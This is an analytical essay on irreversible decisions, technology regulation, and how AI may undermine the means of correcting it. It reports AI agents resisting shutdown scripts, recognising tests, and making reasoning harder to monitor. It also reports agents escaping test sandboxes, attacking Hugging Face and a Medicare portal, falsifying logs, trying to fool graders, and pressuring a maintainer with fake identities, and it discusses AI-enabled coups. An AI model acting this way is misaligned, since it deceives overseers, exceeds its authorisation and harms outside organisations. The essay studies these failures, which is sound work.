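The road is an all-or-nothing choice, but most decisions are about how much to do, and for these the irreversibility effect does not always hold. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein found a condition that settles the question in many cases. As *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) explains, it concerns how doing slightly more in the first period changes the best result a decision-maker can expect in the second. This change depends on the probabilities they assign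 to each state of the world in the second period. If it is a concave function of those probabilities, the prospect of better information never justifies doing more now, and if it is convex, the prospect never justifies doing less.

The road meets the first condition. Let *p* be the probability that the forest is expendable. In the second period a government with a permanent road expects 100*p* − 60, while a government without one can build or not as it likes and expects the larger of 100*p* − 60 and 0. Having built already therefore changes the second-period result by

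min(100*p* − 60, 0)

This function is concave. At *p* = 0.5 it equals −10. If the government learns the truth, *p* becomes either 0 or 1 and the function equals either −60 or 0, an average of −30. The prospect of learning therefore raises the expected loss from having built to 30, up from 10. The first-period gain of 15 would offset a loss of 10 but not a loss of 30.

Epstein's own counterexample is a firm that must buy machines now and can hire workers later, once it knows the price of its product. If workers can easily replace the machines, the firm buys fewer machines while it waits to learn the price. If they cannot, it may buy more, because it will need the machines to profit from a high price.

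Narain and colleagues answer that economists have defined the effect too narrowly. In their view, it holds whenever the prospect of learning moves people closer to the choice that leaves them the most freedom later, and extra machines may be that choice. They consider the true exceptions "somewhat special". A related paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, identifies one exception, which occurs when people are very unwilling to let their consumption vary over time.

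In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a good whose use may cause damage later, while science gradually reveals how much. They asked when the expected progress of science is a reason to use less now. According to Narain and colleagues, the paper's condition for small risks is that a person's prudence must be more than twice their risk aversion. Risk aversion is the dislike of gambles, and prudence is the tendency to set more aside when the future becomes less certain.

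If *u* is the utility of consuming *x*, risk aversion is −*u*″/*u*′ and prudence is −*u*‴/*u*″. Economists often assume that people dislike a gamble over a given fraction of their consumption equally at any level of wealth, and they use a constant *c* for how strongly people dislike it. Risk aversion is then *c*/*x* and prudence is (*c* + 1)/*x*, so the condition holds only if *c* is below 1. Economists commonly use values of 1 or more. When *c* is above 1, the prospect of better science is a reason to use more of the good now, because people who know more later can protect themselves better and need less of a reserve.

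The dispute is about how the prospect of learning changes the right amount of caution. Even where that prospect calls for less caution, a lot of caution may still be right, because the expected damage alone can justify it.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

The irreversibility effect does not clearly apply to climate policy, even though carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found that even the simplest model of warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem does not settle the question. When they added learning to an existing numerical model, the prospect of better information about the damage justified smaller cuts in emissions now for most parameter values.

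Spending on prevention can also be irreversible. A power company that builds a wind farm cannot get its money back if warming turns out to be mild. The OECD gives fishing fleets as another example of an investment that owners cannot easily put to a different use. In the 1990s the American economist Charles Kolstad modelled sunk investment and accumulating gas together and found that the investment could matter more than the gas. People who have emitted too much can still make up for it by emitting less later, unless they would need to cut more than their total emissions at that time.

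In these models, damage grows smoothly with the amount of greenhouse gas. They fit poorly if warming can set off a change, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, that later emissions cuts would not reverse.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued more broadly in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that precautions against one irreversible harm often cause another, so a rule of avoiding irreversible harm is not enough to determine which risk to take. A regulator that delays a new drug may prevent deaths from its side effects, but patients who needed the drug may die in the meantime. In the forest example, suppose waiting also causes a permanent loss of *L*. Waiting is then worth 20 − *L*, and the government should build now if *L* is more than 15.

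Sunstein is right that we need to count the harms precautions cause as well as the harms they prevent, but a permanent loss should count for more if it also removes the ability to correct mistakes. Precautions can also remove that ability, for example by giving an agency powers that nobody can take back.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at MIT, applied this reasoning to technologies such as generative AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, an economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. Their example is schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after the harm to learning became clear.

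Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. The probability μ that one is coming falls with each year that passes without one. In the model, the damage is proportional to the quality of the new technology, because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it.

Let *O* and *N* be the output of a sector under the old and new technologies, growing at rates *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ. Let *h* be the yearly chance of the disaster if one is coming, η the chance that a sector cannot switch back, δ the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, and ρ the rate at which society discounts the future. If damage is at least as large as output, a sector should adopt when

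*N* − *O* > μ*h*η × [*O*/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − 1)*N*/(ρ − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is what the sector gains this year by using the new technology. On the right, μ*h*η is the chance that a disaster happens this year and traps the sector, and the term in brackets is the present value of what the sector would then lose. Sectors with low δ adopt first, and the rest follow as μ falls.

Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which a new technology has a 20 per cent initial chance of leading to disaster. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The damage is one to five times output, and the odds of being trapped are even. The discount rate is 4 per cent, and the old technology grows at 2 per cent a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 per cent.

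When the possible damage is large, a technology that brings faster growth should spread more slowly, because a trapped sector's losses grow faster too. In the formula, faster growth raises the factor 1/(ρ − *g*ₙ) from 71 to 500, so permanent damage weighs seven times as much. The benefits also grow, but most of them lie in the future, so a short delay reduces them little. In sectors where damage is smaller than output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

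The lengths of time are less reliable than the direction of the result. The factor of 500 comes entirely from the small gap between the 3.8 per cent growth rate and the discount rate. The example also assumes that the new technology starts no better than the old one. In the slower-growing case, the formula implies that no sector should adopt the new technology for about 18 years, by which time it is only 11 per cent better. A technology that was much better from the start would justify earlier use.

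The same formula can be used to value the power to correct. Its right side is proportional to η, which falls as switching back gets easier, so adoption becomes worthwhile sooner when it is easier to switch back. With the slower-growing technology, cutting η from 0.5 to 0.1 brings full adoption forward from a little over 40 years to about 22. A society that maintains its old systems and keeps people who can run them can therefore be less cautious about new ones.

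### Why firms act too soon

Firms in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. In the forest example, if a private company builds the road and bears only a third of the possible loss, building now is worth 15 + 20 − 10 = 25 to the company, more than the 20 it would get by waiting. The public gets 5 when it could have had 20. The company will build too soon whenever it bears less than half the loss. Gollier and Treich (2003) likewise concluded that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy.

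Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes set separately for each sector could correct the timing of adoption. A single tax for all sectors can delay adoption but cannot change which sectors adopt first, and the most dangerous uses may be among the most profitable. They suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date while letting the others choose when to adopt it. A regulator would need a fair idea of which sectors are the most dangerous.

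They also call their model a first attempt and list its gaps. They assume that society is neutral about risk, although the economist Charles Jones had found that the case for accepting a small risk of extinction depends heavily on how much people dislike risk. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. If people learn mostly through use, they learn less by waiting, and letting a few sectors adopt the technology early may be worthwhile.

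### Speed limits

In a later model, from *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), people learn about a technology both by scaling it up, which is risky because they cannot scale it down again, and by letting time pass, which delays the benefits. A firm controls the technology and may know more about it than the regulator does. The firm is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

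The regulator in this model should cap how far the technology can grow in each period and adjust the cap as information arrives. It should set the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. If the firm goes up to the cap, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the firm stops short, it must have learned something discouraging or see a benefit in waiting. Because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, any reason strong enough to hold the firm back is also strong enough to justify holding back for society's sake.

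Society therefore does at least as well on average as it would with the regulator in charge, whatever the firm knows and however much it likes risk. No other policy guarantees more in the worst case. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the policies with this guarantee, only the moving cap gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later.

That guarantee assumes a regulator that shares society's interests, can measure how far the technology has grown, and can enforce the cap. The FAA fell short on the first two with the 737 MAX. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to monitor them.

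## Have AI systems already interfered with the means of correcting them?

AI systems have already interfered with the means of correcting them, both in laboratory tests and on the open internet, though people have so far been able to stop the systems once they decided to. Most of the interference affected detection and attribution. AI agents (models that carry out tasks by running programs or using websites) have falsified records of their own work and looked for ways to fool the software that graded them. But some of the longest delays in correction came from people who already knew something was wrong.

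Researchers choose the conditions of a laboratory test and often make them extreme on purpose, so the result shows what a model can do but not how often it will do it. Incidents outside the laboratory show what has happened without anyone intending it, but their causes are harder to establish.

### Experiments with shutdown

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an American non-profit, tested whether models would let people switch them off. They gave each model maths questions and, partway through, told it that asking for the next question would run a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. In an early version that did not tell models to accept shutdown, OpenAI's o3 resisted in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added that instruction, it resisted in 7 of 100.

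Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the instructions were ambiguous. Palisade had asked the models both to finish the questions and to allow the shutdown, without saying which mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told models that allowing shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

Schlatter and colleagues later tested 13 models with many different instructions. The wording made a large difference, but some models interfered with the shutdown script even when told not to. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that most of the results for twelve of these models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance. The paper allows that some leading models may resist shutdown in some situations, but asks whether this is enough to conclude that future models will resist when doing so would cause a catastrophe.

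The ambiguity objection is a good argument against the idea that the models were protecting themselves, since a clear instruction changed what they did. It is less reassuring about the reliability of the off switch, because people often give ambiguous instructions. Even 7 per cent is a high failure rate. If an operator tried to stop ten such agents, and each independently had a 7 per cent chance of resisting, there would be a 52 per cent chance that at least one kept running. But the script was already a weak safeguard because the models had access to it, and the researchers could always end a run from outside.

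### Models that recognise a test

Testing is one of the main ways developers detect dangerous behaviour, and it works less well if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, reported that a model recognised it was in a test about 2 per cent of the time at the start of an experimental training run and 20.6 per cent of the time later in the run. They also found that models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from users, when the models thought they were being tested.

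Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real tasks but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 20.6 per cent of tests, researchers will measure a rate of 4 per cent. If it recognises 90 per cent, they will measure 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the true rate. The reported level of 20.6 per cent would therefore distort test results only slightly, and the rise in recognition is more worrying. Researchers mostly identify recognition by reading what the model writes, so they may miss cases where it recognises a test without writing so.

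### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers use other software to search this text for signs of misbehaviour. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said that this monitoring had become harder. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control its chain of thought better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. The model's technical documentation, as quoted by The Stack, describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial".

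OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitors. Astra could deliberately perform badly without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without being caught. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages in innocent-looking text. The company thinks the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, because a model has to write more down to do harder tasks.

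OpenAI also says that Astra is better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In other tests, it was better at staying within its authorised scope. If the flags came from a monitor that reads the chain of thought, they are hard to interpret. Flags would halve if the model misbehaved half as often, but also if it misbehaved just as often and the monitor detected 40 per cent of cases instead of 80. Tests that check the model's actions are better evidence, provided the model does not recognise them as tests.

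Astra also uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers of the model repeatedly. This can let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and taking the technique further, which could eventually leave nobody able to read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard.

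### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on hacking challenges in simulated networks, over 122 runs. To measure the models' full abilities, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the simulation and took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

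In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent tried to get around the maintainer's authority by inventing several identities and using them to pressure the maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and to obscure who was responsible. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence that any of the 19 actions did real harm.

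Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These rates do not reliably show how often the models misbehave, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and that agent left behind accounts and files that later agents found and used.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but the first alert came on 28 July, and AISI's staff ended every run within an hour of it. AISI's general security monitoring had detected unusual data leaving a test machine, but nobody had set up a monitor to watch the agents as they worked. AISI had earlier judged the risk of internet access acceptable, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

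AISI is cautious about the cause. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution. In other runs, it had what it needed and still went outside the task. Nobody had told the agents what they could not do online. AISI also cannot be sure that the agent always knew it was dealing with real people, since its challenge was fictional. If it did not know, it did real harm while treating the world as a test, so better behaviour in recognised tests would not have prevented that harm.

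### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Most of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the others ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

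OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI and METR give different accounts of the agents' motive. OpenAI writes in the technical report it published in August that the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters because a general way to fool the scorer would corrupt every result it produced, whereas a stolen answer corrupts only one. METR did not see the agents find such a method by 13 July. The agents spent much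 of their effort trying to evade a check on how they had obtained their answers, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on.

The agents also interfered with the evidence. METR found false entries in about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined. All the false entries were small, obvious trials, and the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the scorer rather than people. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless OpenAI was referring to different logs or runs.

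METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. The model had taken part in the attack they were investigating. They had no specific evidence that it had misled them, but they say they cannot rule this out.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's report showed that it had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but staff traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

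On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded a server. The next day, staff found that agents had taken control of it, so they took the server offline, rebuilt it and closed the routes they knew about. They resumed the tests on 7 July, and within a day agents were back on the internet.

The activity had been detected on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and staff had correctly traced it to the test. The people with the power to stop the test did not think they needed to. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That would help only if the people who received the alert then stopped the test. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

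The remedy of 5 July failed partly because it rebuilt the server but left the model unchanged. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet, and training had sometimes rewarded them for getting round restrictions. A fault learned in training can therefore persist after the software flaw that first allowed it is fixed.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and was told it already had.

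OpenAI then shut the test down. By 23 July, staff reported that they had stopped everything running the family of research models, but six days later they found and stopped another version. No published account describes agents preventing OpenAI from switching them off.

### How the companies and investigators read it

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It has good evidence about the tasks. The test had 898, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also says that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

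The word "outlier" is harder to accept after AISI's incident, which happened within two weeks, in another organisation's test, and mostly involved another company's model. But AISI had also switched off filters and sometimes set tasks that seemed impossible, which fits OpenAI's account of the causes. OpenAI's review found that attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more frequent during one of the training runs behind the research model, which suggests that the behaviour was developing before the rare circumstances arose.

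METR found that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway to help the group. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's account of the attack, drew a milder conclusion. According to Fortune (2026), he said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious as it mapped out what it could do. Both conclusions can be true, because an agent can avoid needless damage and still ignore a limit it has recognised.

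Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported that some sceptics suggested incidents like these were publicity stunts to show off powerful products. That is unlikely in the Hugging Face case, because the company announced the attack in July, several days before anyone had connected it with OpenAI.

How the behaviour arose is less certain, because OpenAI is the only source for much of the evidence. The seven questions that METR and OpenAI agreed on for the investigation did not include how training had produced the behaviour or whether the planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to study such causes and accepts that this could take weeks or months. METR's investigators also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI gave them far more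 access than the Post Office gave Second Sight, including more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and twice invited them back to see more data.

### The Medicare portal and other breaches

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The portal had blocked its access to some information, and the agent found a way round the block. It reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

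The Australian government did not notice the breach. OpenAI found it on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past behaviour after the Hugging Face attack. It told the government 30 days later, on 10 September, by emailing a public inbox that researchers use to report security flaws. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the total delay at 84 days.

Services Australia, the agency that received the email, took another five days to tell the country's cyber-intelligence agency, and the public heard on 24 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported on emails and texts showing delays in Canberra as well. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the late notice. He also said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government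 health portal* (2026).

Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed breaches of their own. Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report from bzh.life, says Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May and describes this as the first known case of its kind. Anthropic's tests had started earlier, however.

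### How long correction took

The table covers the incidents with the fullest public timelines. OpenAI's earlier trouble with its test environment has its own row because staff noticed it and tried to fix it before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Incident | Date | Who noticed first | Delay | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents get out of OpenAI's test environment | 26 May 2026 | An internal team, at about the same time | 40 days until staff took the server offline | Rebuilt server; agents were online again within a day of the tests resuming |
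| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in a later review | 54 days to find it, then 30 to tell the government | Forensic investigation; minister asks for the data to move to a safer site |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 9 days from the first break-in until OpenAI identified its agents | Hugging Face cuts off access; OpenAI ends the test and shuts down the model |
| AISI's hacking test | 25–28 July | AISI's security team | About 3 days | All runs ended within an hour; AISI and GitHub remove what the agents left behind |

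People found all of these failures and stopped the ones that were still going on. The delays were short compared with those in Horizon or Lysenkoism. But an outside company noticed the Hugging Face attack before OpenAI connected it with its own agents, and OpenAI's first repair did not last. The longest delay, over Medicare, occurred mostly because nobody was looking at first, and then a company that knew about the failure took a month to send an email about it. Skilled concealment played little part in that delay.

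Like the table of historical cases, this one leaves out failures that nobody has detected. The Medicare breach probably appears in it only because the Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to search its records. AISI is now auditing its own past tests for similar behaviour.

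## Could AI weaken the institutions that correct failures?

AI could weaken these institutions even if every system stayed under its owner's control. People who rely on AI may lose the skill or habit of checking it, and governments that no longer need people's work may take less notice of their complaints. A small group with enough obedient AI might also seize power and keep it. Researchers have measured over-reliance and loss of skill in a few short studies, but the evidence for the political dangers is argument and historical comparison. AI can also help people correct failures, and there is some evidence that it already does.

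### Errors that weaken the checks on them

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, are concerned with everyday uses of AI, in which answers can be wrong but plausible. They argue that some failures "degrade correction", meaning that they weaken the people and procedures that would have caught them. Their framework has five layers:

- **Epistemic integrity:** the system presents evidence and uncertainty honestly. It fails if, for example, an AI cites a real document that does not support its claim.
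- **Control integrity:** the system acts only on instructions from people entitled to give them. It fails if an AI obeys a command that someone has hidden in an email.
- **Temporal integrity:** the system stays safe over long conversations and after updates. It fails if an AI stores a false statement and later treats it as established fact.
- **Organisational integrity:** the institution can still audit the system, overrule it and hold someone responsible.
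- **Ecosystem integrity:** the wider stock of information stays varied and reliable. It fails if AI-written text crowds out the independent sources that people would use to check an AI.

At the organisational layer, the paper warns of "fictional human oversight", in which a person formally approves each decision but lacks the time, evidence or authority to reject it. The paper classifies these problems but does not measure how common they are. It suggests measurements, such as planting known errors in the work reviewers check and counting how many they catch.

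Such a test matters because a more accurate AI can leave more errors uncorrected. Suppose an AI handles 10,000 cases and gets 2 per cent wrong, and a careful reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors, leaving 40 uncorrected. If a better AI gets only 1 per cent wrong, but the reviewer comes to trust it and catches only 20 per cent of the errors, 80 remain.

### Studies of over-reliance and lost skill

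In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All the doctors had been trained to use AI and could consult ChatGPT's advice. Half got correct advice throughout, while the other half got wrong advice in three of the cases. Average scores were 85 per cent with correct advice and 73 per cent with flawed advice. The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may reflect help from the correct advice.

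Gaudeul and colleagues tested human oversight more directly for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with an AI's advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one, so having a person make the final decision did little to filter out the bias.

People may also get worse at a task they used to do well. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to AI in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Each of the 19 doctors had done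 more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

Randomised experiments give firmer evidence about learners. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school pupils practise maths with ordinary GPT-4, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. Pupils with ordinary GPT-4 did much better during practice, but in a later exam where no one could use AI, they scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had practised without it. The version with hints largely removed this harm.

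*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found something similar among 52 mostly junior programmers. Those who learned an unfamiliar software library with AI help averaged 50 per cent in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who worked without it. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill they would need to find a mistake in the AI's code.

None of these studies followed people for years, and several used models that are now old. The school and programming experiments show people failing to acquire a skill rather than losing one. Such failure to learn could still weaken correction in the long run, because experienced reviewers retire and need skilled replacements.

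### A model of irreversible dependency

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model how far this could go. In their model, *H* is human capability, *D* is the share of work people delegate to AI, and *K* is the AI's capability, all between 0 and 1. If everyone feels the same social pressure to delegate, the equations are

*H*′ = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

*D*′ = *D*(1 − *D*)[γ(*K* − *H*) + δ*D*]

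The first equation assumes three things: people need some existing skill to learn more, they need practice to learn, and they forget what they do not use. The parameters α and β set how fast people learn and forget, and a small constant, ε = 0.01, lets them relearn a little even when they have no skill left. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are (γ) and when others are delegating (δ).

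Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with these rules. Human capability stayed above 0.8 while *K* was below 0.8, but fell to 0.59 when *K* was 0.85 and to 0.16 when *K* was 0.9. With *K* at 0.9, making people do a fifth of their tasks without AI roughly doubled their remaining capability, to 0.31. The simulations assume that AI can do about 70 per cent of tasks and that its capability does not change over time.

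The data behind the model are thin. Park and colleagues estimated the speed of forgetting partly from the Polish and Turkish studies, treating the Turkish pupils' lower scores as skill they had lost. They also converted a finding that 38 per cent of airline pilots failed certain tasks into a 38 per cent loss of capability. The model fits maths scores from 15 countries well, but they concede that the fit does not establish a cause. They also call the threshold near 0.85 a hypothesis, because the evidence supports the rates of decline but not the sudden collapse.

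The paper's claim that the loss is practically irreversible is weaker than it sounds. It rests on people with almost no skill relearning at the very slow rate αε, but in the first equation that is only the starting rate, and learning speeds up as skill returns. If people stop delegating altogether, going from zero to half of full capability takes about 4.6/α units of time, only about twice as long as starting from a tenth of full capability. In the model, people have no reason to take the work back because the AI is still available and still better than they are. A decision to practise could remove this block on correction, as long as someone is left to teach.

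### If governments and firms no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies, states and cultures have served people's interests partly because they could not work without people. A government needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its orders and soldiers to defend it, so it has reason to keep them fairly content. Firms depend on employees and customers in a similar way.

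If AI does people's work more cheaply, firms will replace them, and firms that refuse will lose business to those that don't. The state then gets more of its revenue from AI companies and less from wages, and can run its offices and police with fewer people. AI also produces more of what people read and watch. Each change makes the others harder to resist. For example, people who have lost economic power have less influence over the government that might have protected their jobs. All this can happen without an AI seizing control, and each step may look sensible to whoever takes it.

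This would weaken people's authority to correct failures more than their ability to detect them. They might know exactly what was going wrong and still have no way to make anyone change it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out society's response and includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People form movements, change their minds and fight over new technologies, and their response depends on what they expect as well as on what the technology does. A political movement against AI could therefore start before most of the harm arrived, just as a bank run can start from a false rumour.

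That is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly. But Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and argue that competition would wear down those who resisted. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so people may become less able to resist as their economic role shrinks. Jedlička's view is not very reassuring either, since he expects that the prospect of very powerful AI could itself cause major social conflict.

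A legal paper, *How to Count AIs* (2026), replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This reply is strongest early on, while governments still depend on voters in other ways. Later, it holds only if those in power keep respecting votes they no longer need, which is the point in dispute. Elections are also an imprecise way to correct failures, as Dutch parents found after the benefits scandal.

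*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that this kind of outcome is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It asks why people could not deal with the problems as they emerged, and argues that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI reliably served people's interests. Honest AI advisers could also warn people that they were losing influence. But a lot depends on whose interests the AI serves, because an AI that faithfully serves a ministry may make the ministry harder for citizens to challenge.

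### What oil states suggest

Some states have depended little on their people's work because they lived on oil. In *Oil countries what kind of capitalism?*, Paldam and Saadaoui (2025) looked at 18 OPEC members that were poor when oil was found. They argue that wealth normally leads to democracy, but that in these countries it mostly strengthened the existing authoritarian rule.

Norway is a counterexample. UCLA Luskin's *Can Norway Keep Its Democratic Edge Amid Rising Inequality?* reports that democratic accountability there has remained remarkably high despite the oil. Political scientists still disagree about whether oil harms democracy in general or only under some conditions. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, so perhaps a windfall tends to preserve whatever institutions a country already has.

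Oil replaced only the state's need for tax. Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, courts and army, and AI might eventually do much of that work as well. Established democracies have less to fear than Kulveit and colleagues suggest if AI affects them as oil has, but this difference is a reason to doubt that it will.

### Coups with fewer accomplices

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back, and the Assembly voted to end martial law within about three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited the vote to the resistance of citizens and the passive conduct of the soldiers and police.

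Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this safeguard. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the government later uses, and the government might not discover it until too late. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover or break into their opponents' computers.

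For now, anyone attempting a coup needs many people to cooperate, because armies and police forces are made up mostly of people. Officials would have to approve replacing them with AI, and could refuse. The danger therefore depends on how much military and police work governments hand over to AI, and on who controls that AI. Governments might hand over this work gradually and for good reasons, such as protecting soldiers' lives.

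A plotter's rivals would probably have powerful AI too. Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about three months on average, which suggests that a lead is hard to keep. But if AI development speeds up sharply, three months might be a decisive lead. A plotter would also have to trust his own AI with weapons or government computers. OpenAI could not keep its agents inside a test in July 2026, so he might end up giving power to systems he could not control.

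### What has ended regimes

In Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, the question is whether an institution could make itself last almost indefinitely. The paper concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI able to do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. It describes four things that have brought down or changed past governments, and how AGI might remove each of them:

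| What has ended or changed regimes | How AGI might remove it |
|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | A world government or a single dominant power would have no strong outsiders to fear |
| Ageing and death | AI systems do not age, and medical advances might keep human rulers alive |
| Technological and social change | Upheavals would become rarer once people had made all the major inventions |
| Internal rebellion | Loyal AI systems could outnumber potential rebels and watch them cheaply |

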